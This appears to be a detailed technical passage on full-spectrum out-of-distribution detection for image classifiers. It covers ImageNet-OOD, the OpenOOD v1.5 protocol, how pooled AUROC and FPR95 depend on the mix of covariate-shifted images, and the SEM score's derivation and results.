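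ImageNet-OOD takes its images from ImageNet-21K so that they differ from ImageNet in class but as little as possible in appearance. Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky started with a cleaned-up version of ImageNet-21K and removed all 1,000 ImageNet classes, along with their broader and narrower categories in WordNet. They removed "frozen dessert", for instance, because it can include ice cream, which is an ImageNet class. They also removed everything under "organism" because WordNet's links between living things are unreliable. For example, the class "herbivore" contains pictures of cattle, but WordNet does not connect it to the ImageNet class for cattle.

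Next they removed ambiguous classes, like the cat in the dog-and-vehicle example, and then selected the final classes by hand. They rejected "Aqualung" at this stage because nearly all its pictures show a scuba diver, which is an ImageNet class. After a final review of the images, 31,807 remained in 637 classes.

The resulting dataset is clean but leaves out animals and plants, which have some of the finest distinctions between classes. A detector could do well on it and still accept an unfamiliar bird species as in-distribution. NINCO complements it by covering many such cases, though it has far fewer classes and its images come from other sources.

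### Are closer inputs always harder to detect?

The terms "near" and "far" suggest that inputs are harder to detect the more similar they are to the training data. Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky found evidence for this as a general trend. They grouped ImageNet-OOD images by their distance from the nearest ImageNet image, and detectors tended to do better on the more distant groups.

*The Invisible Gorilla Effect in Out-of-distribution Detection* (Anthony, Liang et al., 2026) describes an exception. The title refers to a psychology experiment in which many people counting basketball passes between players in white shirts failed to notice a person in a black gorilla suit walking through the scene. Later research found that people notice an unexpected object more often when it resembles what they are watching. The paper tests 40 detectors on seven benchmarks to see whether something similar holds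 for them.

Anthony and colleagues' main example is a classifier that decides whether a skin lesion is malignant or benign. They trained it on photographs without ink marks, then tested whether detectors would flag photographs with them. With the Mahalanobis score, the AUROC was 76.98% for red ink and 63.64% for green, purple and black ink together, even though red is closer to the average colour of a lesion and might be expected to be harder to detect. They also report that the AUROC was 31.5% higher for red ink than for black. This is probably a relative difference, which would put the AUROC for black ink at about 58.5%.

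These numbers come from only 22 photographs with red ink, compared with 839 with black and 1,481 with purple. A statistical test found a clear difference between red and green ink across 25 trained models, but every model was tested on the same few photographs. The test is therefore evidence that the result holds when the model is retrained, but little evidence that it would hold for another 22 photographs. The result also depends on which layer of the network supplies the features. With some layers, red ink was no easier to detect than purple or black.

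Larger experiments show the same pattern, but with smaller effects. Some skin photographs include a coloured calibration chart, and Anthony and colleagues digitally changed the charts' colours. Turning red, orange and yellow charts black lowered the Mahalanobis score's AUROC from 96.71% to 93.77%. Giving the other charts the colour of a lesion raised it from 95.40% to 96.11%. Colour is the likely cause, because nothing else about the charts changed.

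A test with chest X-rays provides the best evidence that the training task matters. Anthony and colleagues trained classifiers to recognise enlarged hearts, which appear bright, and added small squares to the test images. Bright squares were easier to detect than dark ones, with an average AUROC difference of 6.31%. When they trained new classifiers on images with darkened hearts, dark squares became easier to detect, by 4.28%. The squares covered the same share of the image in both cases, so size cannot explain the reversal.

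The weighting in the Mahalanobis score may explain this. Anthony and colleagues found that differences in ink colour tended to lie along the high-variance directions that the score discounts, so an ink mark of an unusual colour may add little to the distance. Removing the five directions most sensitive to colour narrowed the gap for several methods. Across the ink and chart tests, feature-based methods lost an average of 7.1 percentage points of AUROC when the colour differed from the lesion's, compared with 1.5 points for methods that rely on the network's final layers.

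The study provides less evidence about unknown classes. An ink mark doesn't change whether a lesion is malignant, so most of these images have a covariate shift, although Anthony and colleagues want detectors to flag them. Only the two industrial benchmarks, with ink on pills and metal nuts, involve a new class of defect, and they contain 18 and 16 OOD images. For the metal nuts, the supplementary tables are inconsistent about whether black or blue ink is the similar colour. The findings do show that when the unusual part of an image is small, overall similarity to the training data doesn't reliably indicate how hard the image is to detect, but large colour charts were easy to detect in any colour.

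### Near-OOD images beside csID images

Each of Zhang and colleagues' near-OOD groups includes a dataset from the same source as the ID images. SSB-hard and ImageNet are both drawn from ImageNet-21K, and CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 both come from the larger Tiny Images collection. Their classes differ, but their images look much alike. csID images belong to the ID classes but look different from the ID images. A score that responds to any kind of unfamiliarity may therefore give a csID image a higher strangeness ranking than a near-OOD one. Far-OOD images often differ in both class and appearance, so they are more likely to rank as the strangest.

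In the dog-and-car example, the energy score's AUROC fell when the blurred dog counted as known, and the drop came entirely from the wolf. With both dogs in the test, the AUROC is 50% against the wolf and still 100% against the page of text.

A score that depended only on appearance would do even worse. It could not distinguish near-OOD images that look just like the ID images, so its AUROC on them would be 50%. If half the known images were csID, and the score ranked every csID image below the near-OOD images, its AUROC would fall to 25%. Such a score could still do well on far-OOD images in a standard test, where an unusual appearance is a sign of an unknown class.

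## The test protocol and what its numbers measure

In the last example, making half of the known images csID lowered the AUROC from 50% to 25%, and a smaller share would have lowered it less. The result of a full-spectrum test therefore depends on how many csID images it contains, where they come from and how researchers combine them with ordinary images. Zhang and colleagues fixed these choices for ImageNet in OpenOOD v1.5.

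### From training to scoring

The protocol starts with a classifier trained only on the ID classes. For ImageNet, Zhang and colleagues test post-hoc detectors on a ready-made ResNet-50 and on two transformer networks. For ImageNet-200, they train a ResNet-18 three times, which shows how much the results vary between training runs. The ImageNet results don't include this variation, so a difference of a few tenths of a point between two detectors in those results means little.

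Many detectors have settings to choose, such as the ceiling in ReAct or $k$ in the KNN score. To choose them, Zhang and colleagues set aside 5,000 of ImageNet's 50,000 official validation images and keep the other 45,000 for the test. They also set aside 1,763 images from OpenImage-O as examples of unknown classes. They then test each detector with the setting that gave the highest AUROC on these tuning images. Some earlier papers had tuned their detectors on the test images, which makes results look better than they would be in use. In their 2022 benchmarks, Yang and colleagues reserved 1,000 notMNIST images for tuning, although notMNIST was also one of their near-OOD test sets.

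The newer procedure is stricter but has two weaknesses. The unknown images used for tuning come from the same collection as one of the far-OOD test sets, so tuning may favour detectors that respond to the look of that collection. The tuning set also contains no csID images, because the full-spectrum version changes only the test, so a setting that made a detector reject every blurred photograph would not be penalised during tuning. In the OpenOOD (2022) code, the automatic search for settings is off by default, so two papers that use the same code may have tuned their detectors differently.

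Some methods also train on images of unknown classes. Zhang and colleagues require these classes to be absent from the OOD test sets. In the first version of OpenOOD, some of them also appeared in the test sets, which turned detection into ordinary classification of classes the model had already seen. For ImageNet-200, the training outliers come from the other 800 ImageNet classes. For the full ImageNet, the protocol provides no training outliers, because it is hard to find images that don't overlap with the test classes.

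In the standard test, the detector scores the 45,000 clean ImageNet images and all the images of one OOD dataset, and the AUROC measures how well the scores separate the two sets. The full-spectrum test uses the same OOD datasets but adds the csID images to the clean ones, treating both as a single group that the detector should accept. Zhang and colleagues repeat the comparison for each OOD dataset and average the results separately over the two near-OOD datasets and the three far-OOD datasets.

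This averaging gives each OOD dataset equal weight, so the 5,879 images of NINCO count as much as the 49,000 of SSB-hard. On the known side, each image has equal weight, so a large csID dataset counts for more than a small one.

### Where the csID images come from

The csID images come from three datasets that researchers already used to test OOD generalisation.

| Known images | How they differ from the training data | Number | Share of known images |
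|---|---|---|---|
| Clean ImageNet | No deliberate change | 45,000 | 47% |
| ImageNet-C | Corruptions such as blur and noise | 10,000 | 11% |
| ImageNet-R | Paintings, cartoons, toys, tattoos and other renditions | 30,000 | 32% |
| ImageNet-V2 | New photographs collected in much the same way as ImageNet | 10,000 | 11% |

The ImageNet-C sample contains about 133 images for each combination of the 15 corruption types and five severity levels. Mild and severe corruptions therefore count equally, although mildly corrupted photographs are probably much more common in most uses.

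The photographs in ImageNet-V2 differ from the originals only because a new round of collection never reproduces the first exactly, a subtler change than corruption or restyling. The dataset has three versions of 10,000 images each. Zhang and colleagues write that they use the full dataset but do not give a total for the csID images. The table assumes one version, as is usual, which makes 50,000 csID images. Using all three would make 70,000.

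ImageNet-R supplies 60% of the 50,000 csID images but covers only 200 of the 1,000 classes, so the csID part of the test mainly covers artistic renditions of a fifth of the classes. Renditions make up an even larger share of ImageNet-200, which consists of exactly those 200 classes. It keeps all 30,000 renditions but only about 2,000 images each from ImageNet-C and ImageNet-V2, and it can have at most 10,000 clean images. Renditions are therefore at least two thirds of its known images, compared with about a third for the full ImageNet. Standard results on the two benchmarks are easy to compare, but full-spectrum results also reflect this difference in the share of renditions.

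### A small example

Twelve invented images are enough to show what the protocol measures. Suppose a detector uses the classifier's confidence (MSP) as its score:

| Group | Confidence |
|---|---|
| Clean ID | 0.95, 0.90, 0.85, 0.80 |
| csID | 0.70, 0.60, 0.45, 0.40 |
| Near-OOD | 0.75, 0.50 |
| Far-OOD | 0.30, 0.20 |

All four clean images score higher than both near-OOD images, so the near-OOD AUROC in the standard test is 100%. The detector ranks only two of the eight pairs of csID and near-OOD images correctly, an AUROC of 25%, because 0.70 and 0.60 exceed 0.50 but no csID image exceeds 0.75. With all eight known images in one group, it ranks 10 of 16 pairs correctly, which gives 62.5%. The far-OOD AUROC is 100% in all three cases, since even the lowest csID score is above 0.30.

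A threshold of 0.80 looks perfect in the standard test because it accepts every clean image and rejects every unknown one. But it also rejects all four csID images, which the standard test doesn't include. The threshold would have to fall to 0.40 for the system to accept all four, and the system would then also accept both near-OOD images.

The formal goal that Zhang and colleagues give for detection has a similar gap. They ask for a detector that minimises "open space risk", which is

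$$R = \frac{a_{OOD}}{a_{OOD} + a_{ID}}$$

where $a_{OOD}$ is the share of OOD images that the detector accepts and $a_{ID}$ the share of ID images it accepts. At a threshold of 0.80 the risk is zero, even with the csID images counted as ID. It would also be zero if the detector accepted only the image with a confidence of 0.95 and refused the other eleven. Once a detector accepts no unknown images, refusing more of the known ones carries no penalty, as long as it still accepts at least one. In practice, as they note, researchers use AUROC, which does depend on how the known images rank.

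### Pooled AUROC as a weighted average

The pooled result of 62.5% is exactly halfway between 100% and 25%. This follows from the definition of AUROC. If $s_1, \dots, s_n$ are the scores of the known images and $u_1, \dots, u_m$ those of the unknown ones, then

$$A = \frac{1}{nm} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \sum_{j=1}^{m} \mathbf{1}[s_i > u_j]$$

The term $\mathbf{1}[s_i > u_j]$ equals one if the known image has the higher score and zero otherwise, with a half for ties. Now split the known images into $n_c$ clean and $n_s$ csID images. The sum over the clean images equals $n_c m A_c$, where $A_c$ is the AUROC for clean images alone. The sum over the csID images equals $n_s m A_s$. Adding the two sums and dividing by the total number of pairs gives

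$$A_{pooled} = \frac{n_c A_c + n_s A_s}{n_c + n_s}$$

Pooled AUROC is the average of the two separate AUROCs, weighted by the number of images in each group. This holds for every detector, regardless of how its scores are distributed. It also holds for the average over several OOD datasets, because the known images are the same each time.

Solving for $A_s$ recovers a number that the full-spectrum results leave out:

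$$A_s = A_{pooled} - \frac{n_c}{n_s}\,(A_c - A_{pooled})$$

In the results that Zhang and colleagues report for MSP on ImageNet, near-OOD AUROC falls from 76.02% in the standard test to 60.79% in the full-spectrum test. With 45,000 clean and 50,000 csID images, the AUROC for csID against near-OOD is

$$60.79 - 0.9 \times (76.02 - 60.79) \approx 47.1\%$$

This is slightly below chance, so an altered image of a known class receives a higher confidence than an image of an unknown class just under half the time. If the test used all three versions of ImageNet-V2, the figure would be 51.0%, slightly above chance. Either way, MSP is almost useless for telling csID images from near-OOD ones, which is hard to see from the pooled score of 60.79%.

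Part of this comes from the test set rather than the detector. Bitterwolf and colleagues found known objects in 41.6% of the SSB-hard images they checked. These are ordinary photographs of things the classifier has learned, so they will tend to receive higher confidence than a cartoon or a badly blurred picture. Those comparisons count against MSP even though its ranking is reasonable. A cleaner near-OOD set would probably raise the figure, but by how much is unknown.

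MSP's AUROC against far-OOD images falls from 85.23% on the standard test to 72.32% when csID images are included. This implies an AUROC of about 60.7% for the csID images alone, which is better than chance but much worse than the standard result.

### How the mix changes the score

The drop from a detector's standard AUROC to its full-spectrum AUROC understates how much worse it does on csID images than on clean ones. By the same formula, the drop equals the gap between the two separate AUROCs multiplied by the share of known images that are csID. For MSP on near-OOD, the gap is about 29 points, but the drop is only about 15 because roughly half of the known images are csID.

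A different mix of known images would have changed the result without changing the classifier or any individual score. MSP's pooled near-OOD AUROC would have been about 73% if a tenth of the known images had been csID, and about 50% if nine tenths had been.

This effect can be strong, as in the 2022 benchmark for handwritten digits, where Yang and colleagues combine 10,000 clean MNIST images with 35,330 csID images. Clean images therefore make up only 22% of the known group. Adding the csID images lowered the energy score's AUROC on notMNIST from 99.67% to 25.49%. The formula implies an AUROC of about 4.5% for the csID images alone, so the score ranked nearly all of them below the letters it was supposed to reject. With the proportions of the ImageNet test, the same two AUROCs would have averaged about 50%. A reader could easily mistake that result for random guessing, even though the detector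 separates clean images from letters almost perfectly and gets csID images almost completely wrong.

Pooling makes sense because a deployed detector applies one threshold to all images, without information about which ones are csID, and has to separate known classes from unknown ones across all of them. But the proportions in the pool should then match those the system will meet in use. A hospital that replaces its scanner may receive almost nothing but csID images, while a factory camera under fixed lighting may receive very few. In the benchmark, ImageNet-R has three times the weight of ImageNet-C mainly because Zhang and colleagues used all of ImageNet-R but only a sample of ImageNet-C.

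Reporting $A_c$ and $A_s$ separately avoids the problem, and readers can still calculate the pooled AUROC for any mix. The same argument applies to the three csID datasets. An average of 47% could come from similar results on all three, or from a good result on new photographs and a very poor one on drawings.

A less common metric, AUPR, depends even more directly on the counts. It is the area under the precision-recall curve, where precision is the share of images assigned to the positive class that belong to it. For random scores, AUPR is about equal to the share of positive images in the test. Yang and colleagues treat known images as positive. When they compare MNIST with the 10,000 test images of CIFAR-10, random scores would give an AUPR of 50% in the standard test but 82% in the full-spectrum test, because the full-spectrum test contains more known images. The energy score's full-spectrum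 AUPR on this dataset is 86.36%, even though its AUROC is 50.95%, close to the 50% that random scores would give.

### Correct acceptance with the wrong label

AUROC measures how often the detector ranks known images above unknown ones, regardless of the labels the classifier gives them. A blurred image of a dog that the classifier calls a car with a confidence of 0.70 contributes as much to the AUROC as one it correctly calls a dog with the same confidence. But Lu and colleagues note that the full-spectrum task also requires correct labels for the known images.

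Zhang and colleagues therefore report classification accuracy next to AUROC. For the ResNet-50, accuracy is 76.18% on clean images and 54.35% in the full-spectrum test, which implies about 35% on the 50,000 csID images alone. Low accuracy limits what any detector can achieve, even one with a full-spectrum AUROC of 100%. If a threshold accepts 95% of the known images and the classifier labels only 54.35% of them correctly, at least 40.65% of all known images pass the detector with a wrong label.

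Pooled accuracy has the same weakness as pooled AUROC. It can rise even when a model gets worse at classifying clean images (ordinary photographs). StyleAugment, a training method that redraws photographs in other visual styles, raised pooled accuracy from 54.35% to 55.44% but lowered accuracy on clean images from 76.18% to 74.68%.

### Where the threshold comes from

FPR95 measures performance at one threshold, so it depends on which images set that threshold. Yang et al. and Lu et al. treat ID as the positive class and choose the threshold that accepts 95% of ID images. Zhang et al. treat OOD as the positive class and choose the threshold that detects 95% of OOD images.

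A second choice is whether "known images" means only the clean ones or the whole pool. The near-OOD results for the twelve images differ across the four combinations of the two choices. With so few images, 95% of a group means all of it.

| Positive class | Known images used | Threshold | Near-OOD FPR95 | What the figure counts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ID | Clean only | 0.80 | 0% | Unknown images accepted |
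| ID | Clean and csID | 0.40 | 100% | Unknown images accepted |
| OOD | Clean only | Just above 0.75 | 0% | Clean images refused |
| OOD | Clean and csID | Just above 0.75 | 50% | Known images refused |

The scores are the same in every row. Two papers could report FPR95 values of 0% and 100% for the same detector on the same images.

When ID is the positive class and the threshold is set on the pooled ID and csID images, it must be low enough to accept most csID images. In the ImageNet test, rejecting 5% of the 95,000 known images means rejecting 4,750. Even if all of these were csID, the system would accept 45,250 of the 50,000 csID images, or about 90%. Lowering the threshold to accept them also lets in more OOD images. On notMNIST, Yang and colleagues measured an FPR95 of 1.77% for the energy score in the standard test and 99.99% in the full-spectrum test. The threshold that accepted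 95% of the known digits, including the altered ones, was so low that it also accepted practically every letter.

If the threshold had been set using the clean digits alone, FPR95 would have stayed at 1.77%, because adding csID images would have changed neither the threshold nor the scores of the letters. The system would have refused most of the altered digits, but FPR95 would not have counted those refusals. Setting the threshold on clean images is closer to ordinary practice, since developers rarely have examples of every change in appearance that a system will meet. A full-spectrum test that does this must therefore also report how many csID images the system refuses.

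With OOD as the positive class, each OOD dataset produces its own threshold. In the small example, catching every near-OOD image requires a threshold just above 0.75, while one just above 0.30 is enough for the far-OOD images. The near-OOD and far-OOD figures therefore describe classifiers with different thresholds, although a deployed classifier would have only one. An advantage of this convention is that the pooled figure is again a weighted average, here of 0% refused among the clean images and 100% among the csID images. When ID is the positive class, no such formula applies, because adding csID images moves the threshold.

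### Reporting each behaviour separately

*Feed Two Birds with One Scone*, the 2023 paper that introduced the training method SCONE, keeps clean and csID images separate instead of pooling them as known images. It reports accuracy on each set and calls accuracy on csID images "OOD accuracy". For detection, it reports AUROC and the share of unknown images that the detector accepts when the threshold is set to accept 95% of clean test images.

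The separate figures show trade-offs that a single score would hide. In one comparison, the known images are from CIFAR-10, the csID images have added noise, and the unknown images show house numbers. All three models below use the energy score for detection.

| Training | Clean accuracy | csID accuracy | Unknown images accepted | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 94.84% | 75.05% | 35.59% | 90.96% |
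| Mixup | 93.30% | 79.17% | 97.33% | 18.78% |
| Energy training with unlabelled images | 90.22% | 20.74% | 0.86% | 99.81% |

Mixup, which trains a classifier on blends of two images, improved csID accuracy by about four points but made the detector accept nearly all the house numbers. Energy training made the detector better at rejecting house numbers, but the model lost most of its ability to classify noisy CIFAR-10 images because they were among the unlabelled images it was trained to reject. Someone choosing by AUROC alone would therefore pick the energy-trained model, even though the Mixup model has the highest csID accuracy.

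The results also need to show how many csID images the system accepts and labels correctly. *Feed Two Birds with One Scone* calculates csID accuracy over all csID images, including those that the detector would refuse. Suppose that in the twelve-image example the classifier correctly labels all the clean images and the csID images at 0.70 and 0.45, but gets the other two csID images wrong. At a threshold of 0.80, the reported results would be 100% accuracy on clean images, 50% on csID images and no accepted unknowns. But the system refuses all four csID images, so it answers none of them correctly.

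To cover every required behaviour, a test needs one threshold, chosen on held-out images before the test begins. For clean images and for each csID dataset, it should then report how many images the system labels correctly, how many it labels wrongly and how many it refuses. For the near-OOD and far-OOD datasets, the share refused is enough, because any label would be wrong. The small example gives these results at three thresholds:

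| Threshold | Clean: correct, wrong, refused | csID: correct, wrong, refused | Near-OOD refused | Far-OOD refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 4, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 4 | 2 of 2 | 2 of 2 |
| 0.55 | 4, 0, 0 | 1, 1, 2 | 1 of 2 | 2 of 2 |
| 0.40 | 4, 0, 0 | 2, 2, 0 | 0 of 2 | 2 of 2 |

The pooled near-OOD AUROC is 62.5% in every row because it doesn't depend on the threshold. Separate AUROCs for clean and csID images would still be useful, because they would show whether a better threshold could help. The csID AUROC here is 25%, so no threshold can accept most of the csID images and reject both near-OOD images.

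Lowering the threshold from 0.55 to 0.40 adds one correct answer, but it also adds one wrong label for a known image and one accepted image of an unknown class. Whether that is an improvement depends on how much harm a wrong answer does compared with a refusal.

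## The first benchmarks and the SEM score

The ImageNet protocol developed from a smaller set of experiments. In the 2022 paper that introduced full-spectrum detection, Yang and colleagues built three benchmarks, tested four existing scores on them and proposed a new score, SEM, designed to respond to what an image shows rather than how it looks. Their 2023 journal version has the same benchmarks and main claims. The figures below come from the 2022 version and are a poor guide to current classifiers because the images and networks were small.

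### Digits, objects and chest X-rays

| | DIGITS | OBJECTS | COVID |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training data | MNIST: 60,000 handwritten digits | CIFAR-10: 50,000 photographs in ten classes | BIMCV: 2,443 chest X-rays with COVID-19 and 2,501 without |
| csID | USPS: 9,298 handwritten digits; SVHN: 26,032 house numbers | ImageNet-10: 10,000 photographs; CIFAR-10-C: corrupted CIFAR-10 images | ActMed: 132 chest X-rays; Hannover: 243 chest X-rays |
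| Near-OOD | notMNIST, FashionMNIST | CIFAR-100, Tiny-ImageNet | 544 CT scans, 200 bone X-rays |
| Far-OOD | Textures, CIFAR-10, Tiny-ImageNet, Places365 | MNIST, FashionMNIST, Textures, CIFAR-100-C | MNIST, CIFAR-10, Textures, Tiny-ImageNet |
| Network | LeNet-5, a design from the 1990s | ResNet-18 | ResNet-18 |

DIGITS and OBJECTS each add 10,000 ordinary test images of the known classes. Yang and colleagues built ImageNet-10 by matching each CIFAR-10 class with five classes from the full ImageNet collection and taking 200 test images from each of the five. The classes for "dog" include golden retrievers and African hunting dogs, a wild species less closely related to domestic dogs than wolves are, so the match depends partly on the name.

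In OBJECTS, unlike the other two benchmarks, several unknown datasets have a known counterpart from the same source: CIFAR-100 and CIFAR-10, Tiny-ImageNet and ImageNet-10, CIFAR-100-C and CIFAR-10-C. This is useful because a detector that recognised only the source of an image could not separate the two datasets in any pair. However, the paper doesn't mention removing known classes from Tiny-ImageNet. If they stayed in, a golden retriever would count as known in one dataset and unknown in the other.

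The COVID benchmark simulates a diagnostic system that is trained on X-rays from one source, such as a hospital, and then given X-rays from other hospitals and machines. The training data were more varied than this scenario suggests. According to *On the Composition and Limitations of Publicly Available COVID-19 X-Ray Imaging Datasets* (2020), the BIMCV collection of COVID-19 cases came from 11 hospitals in the Valencia region of Spain.

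The classes are also unclear in COVID's near-OOD group. The CT scans come from a COVID-19 dataset, so at least some show the disease that the classifier has to find. If the class is "COVID-19", those scans show a known class in an unfamiliar format, and a full-spectrum test should count them as csID. They are OOD only if the class is "chest X-ray showing COVID-19". That definition may be sensible for a system built to read X-rays, but it makes the format part of the class, whereas DIGITS treats the difference between handwriting and photographed house numbers as only a change in appearance.

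### Existing scores on the digits

Yang and colleagues tested MSP, ODIN, the energy score and the Mahalanobis score. The table gives AUROC on DIGITS for three of these and for SEM. The first figure in each cell is from the standard test, in which only MNIST digits count as known. The second is from the full-spectrum test, in which USPS and SVHN digits also count as known.

| OOD dataset | MSP | Energy | Mahalanobis | SEM |
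|---|---|---|---|---|
| notMNIST | 88.77 → 32.54 | 99.67 → 25.49 | 88.44 → 79.10 | 99.50 → 96.74 |
| FashionMNIST | 99.44 → 39.71 | 99.90 → 37.64 | 99.72 → 60.42 | 95.02 → 80.20 |
| Textures | 99.34 → 64.34 | 99.93 → 65.02 | 99.81 → 72.42 | 77.26 → 74.45 |
| CIFAR-10 | 98.68 → 52.22 | 99.88 → 50.95 | 99.30 → 67.96 | 94.19 → 69.29 |
| Tiny-ImageNet | 98.78 → 52.94 | 99.79 → 51.89 | 99.37 → 64.31 | 93.70 → 67.54 |
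| Places365 | 98.19 → 50.22 | 99.81 → 48.95 | 99.17 → 65.42 | 93.82 → 67.63 |

The energy score is nearly perfect on all six datasets in the standard test, but it also has the largest drop in the table, on notMNIST. The notMNIST letters have the same plain background as MNIST, while most of the added digits are colour photographs of house numbers.

The Mahalanobis score fell much less on notMNIST. Yang and colleagues suggest that scores computed from a network's output depend largely on covariate shift, while scores computed from features can use more information about content. The results fit this explanation, but they did not test it separately.

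On COVID, MSP reached an average AUROC of only 21.70% on the near-OOD datasets, and the energy score reached 45.47%. Yang and colleagues report standard results only for DIGITS, so we can't tell whether the csID images caused these low figures too. COVID-19 can be hard to see on an X-ray, and a classifier that was unsure about most chest X-rays but confident about CT scans would do worse than chance even without csID images.

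### A control experiment with image statistics

The standard results show that existing scores separate MNIST from other datasets, but not what that separation is based on. Yang and colleagues therefore tried a score that contains almost no class information.

The first layer of an image network slides a set of small filters over the picture. Each filter produces a map of its responses, known as a channel, with height $H$ and width $W$. If $z_{c,h,w}$ is the response of channel $c$ at one position, the mean and standard deviation of the channel are

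$$\mu_c = \frac{1}{HW}\sum_{h,w} z_{c,h,w}, \qquad \sigma_c = \sqrt{\frac{1}{HW}\sum_{h,w}(z_{c,h,w}-\mu_c)^2}$$

The standard LeNet-5 has six channels in its first layer, so an image yields twelve numbers, a mean and a standard deviation for each channel. They reflect properties such as brightness, contrast and the amount of edge in various directions. They contain no information about where the strokes are, since shuffling the positions within a channel would leave its mean and standard deviation unchanged. Researchers use the same kind of statistics to describe style when transferring it from one image to another.

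Yang and colleagues collected these numbers in a vector $x_n$, where $n$ stands for "non-semantic", and estimated its probability density $p(x_n)$ over the training images. In the standard test, they used $p(x_n)$ alone as the detector score. Its AUROC was between 99.79% and 99.97% on all six OOD datasets, with printed averages of 99.78% for near-OOD and 99.96% for far-OOD. With the threshold set to accept 95% of MNIST digits, the detector accepted 0.78% of the letters and almost none of the other OOD images.

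A score that can hardly distinguish a three from an eight thus nearly solves a test meant to measure whether a detector recognises new classes. A high result on that test is no evidence that it does, because the detector could be responding only to a difference in how the images look. The control doesn't prove that the energy score works this way. The stronger evidence is that the energy score's performance collapses when known digits look different as well.

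Yang and colleagues ran the control only with MNIST as the known dataset, and they limit their conclusion to that case. Channel statistics would probably be much worse at separating CIFAR-10 from the similar-looking CIFAR-100. The statistics may also carry some information about content, because a shirt fills more of the frame than a thin handwritten digit.

### Deriving SEM

If detectors respond too much to appearance, one remedy is to measure appearance separately and subtract it. SEM is an attempt to do this. Let $x$ be the features from the top of the network, and suppose they combine semantic features $x_s$, which depend on content, with non-semantic features $x_n$. The score should be high when the content is familiar:

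$$\mathrm{SEM}(x) = \log p(x_s)$$

Nobody knows how to extract $x_s$ cleanly from a network. Yang and colleagues avoid the problem by assuming that content and appearance are statistically independent, so that their densities multiply:

$$p(x) = p(x_s)\,p(x_n)$$

Dividing by $p(x_n)$ and taking logarithms gives a score that doesn't require $x_s$:

$$\mathrm{SEM}(x) = \log p(x) - \log p(x_n)$$

They compute $p(x)$ from the top features and $p(x_n)$ from the first-layer statistics. For both they use a Gaussian mixture, a weighted sum of $M$ bell-shaped densities:

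$$p(x) = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \lambda_m\, \mathcal{N}(x;\, \alpha_m, \beta_m), \qquad \sum_{m=1}^{M} \lambda_m = 1$$

Here $\lambda_m$ is the weight of component $m$, $\alpha_m$ its mean and $\beta_m$ its variance. The mixture for the top features has one component per class, and the mixture for appearance has three. The standard expectation-maximisation algorithm fits all these values to the training images.

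If the top features have more than 50 dimensions, Yang and colleagues first reduce them to 50 with a variant of principal component analysis. It keeps the directions in which images of the same class vary most, rather than those in which all the images vary most, which gives a space less correlated with the classes. This is a curious choice for a score meant to capture content, and their only justification is the hope that known and unknown images will be easier to separate in that space.

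Invented values for the four images from the dog-and-car example show how the subtraction should work:

| Image | $\log p(x)$ | $\log p(x_n)$ | SEM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear dog | −10 | −4 | −6 |
| Blurred dog | −16 | −9 | −7 |
| Wolf | −14 | −4 | −10 |
| Page of text | −40 | −25 | −15 |

The blurred dog ranks below the wolf on $\log p(x)$ alone. Much of its low density comes from its appearance, and subtracting that part moves it above the wolf. The subtraction can also raise the score of an input that should be rejected. The page of text looks so unusual that the subtraction adds 25 points to its score, and SEM rejects it only because its top features are even more unusual. If its $\log p(x_n)$ had been −36, the page would have scored −4, the highest of the four.

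### Fine-tuning the first layer

SEM as tested is not a purely post-hoc score, because Yang and colleagues train the network for ten more epochs (passes through the training data) before they use it. The aim is to make $p(x_n)$ a better measure of whether an image looks like the training source. They create artificial images $x'$ with methods such as Mixup and minimise the ordinary classification loss together with

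$$\mathcal{L}_{src} = \sum_{x'} p(x'_n) - \sum_{x} p(x_n)$$

The loss falls when the channel statistics of real training images become more typical and those of the blended images become less typical. The method refits the mixture after every epoch because the features change during training, and it fits a new mixture to the original training images at the end.

### Results

The table gives the averages over the near-OOD and far-OOD datasets in the full-spectrum test. Mahalanobis had the best AUROC of the four existing scores in every row.

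| Benchmark | Group | Energy AUROC | Mahalanobis AUROC | SEM AUROC | Mahalanobis FPR95 | SEM FPR95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DIGITS | Near | 31.56% | 69.76% | 88.47% | 86.75% | 39.78% |
| DIGITS | Far | 54.20% | 67.53% | 69.73% | 94.30% | 92.50% |
| OBJECTS | Near | 65.91% | 72.50% | 75.73% | 86.87% | 86.77% |
| OBJECTS | Far | 67.01% | 74.38% | 78.42% | 80.07% | 89.87% |
| COVID | Near | 45.47% | 79.96% | 97.24% | 99.69% | 8.37% |
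| COVID | Far | 53.20% | 82.42% | 81.72% | 86.63% | 39.54% |

SEM's clearest successes are on the near-OOD datasets of DIGITS and COVID. On notMNIST, it wrongly accepted 10.93% of the letters as in-distribution, compared with 78.83% for Mahalanobis and more than 99% for the other three methods. On COVID, it wrongly accepted 2.24% of the CT scans and 14.50% of the bone X-rays.

SEM's lead on OBJECTS is small. Yang and colleagues suggest that more complex images force a network to learn more about content, which leaves SEM less to correct. By FPR95, the energy score did better than SEM on the near-OOD group, with 82.71%, and SEM was the worst of the five scores on the far-OOD group. With the threshold set to accept 95% of known images, SEM also accepted 99.70% of MNIST digits.

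SEM's results on COVID's far-OOD datasets were erratic. It rejected every MNIST digit but accepted 85.58% of CIFAR-10's photographs of animals and vehicles as suitable for diagnosis. Its AUROC on CIFAR-10 was 52.50%, against 77.05% for Mahalanobis. The bonus for an unusual appearance may be responsible, as with the page of text, but the experiment doesn't isolate the cause.

In the standard test, SEM performs worse than all four existing scores on five of the six OOD datasets, as the earlier table shows for three of them. On Textures, its AUROC is 77.26%, while the others exceed 99%. This makes sense because appearance is an excellent clue in that test and SEM discards it. The paper understates the loss by reporting a far-OOD average of 94.18% for SEM, when the four results listed above it average 89.74%.

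### Where the improvement comes from

Yang and colleagues also tested the parts of SEM separately on DIGITS, again in the full-spectrum test:

| Score | Near-OOD AUROC | Far-OOD AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| $\log p(x)$ alone | 87.28% | 60.80% |
| $p(x_n)$ alone | 70.27% | 72.58% |
| SEM | 88.47% | 69.73% |
| SEM with raw first-layer features in place of their statistics | 86.54% | 61.26% |

On near-OOD, almost all of SEM's lead over Mahalanobis comes from $p(x)$, an ordinary density estimate on the top features. Subtracting the appearance term, the step SEM is named for, adds only 1.19 points.

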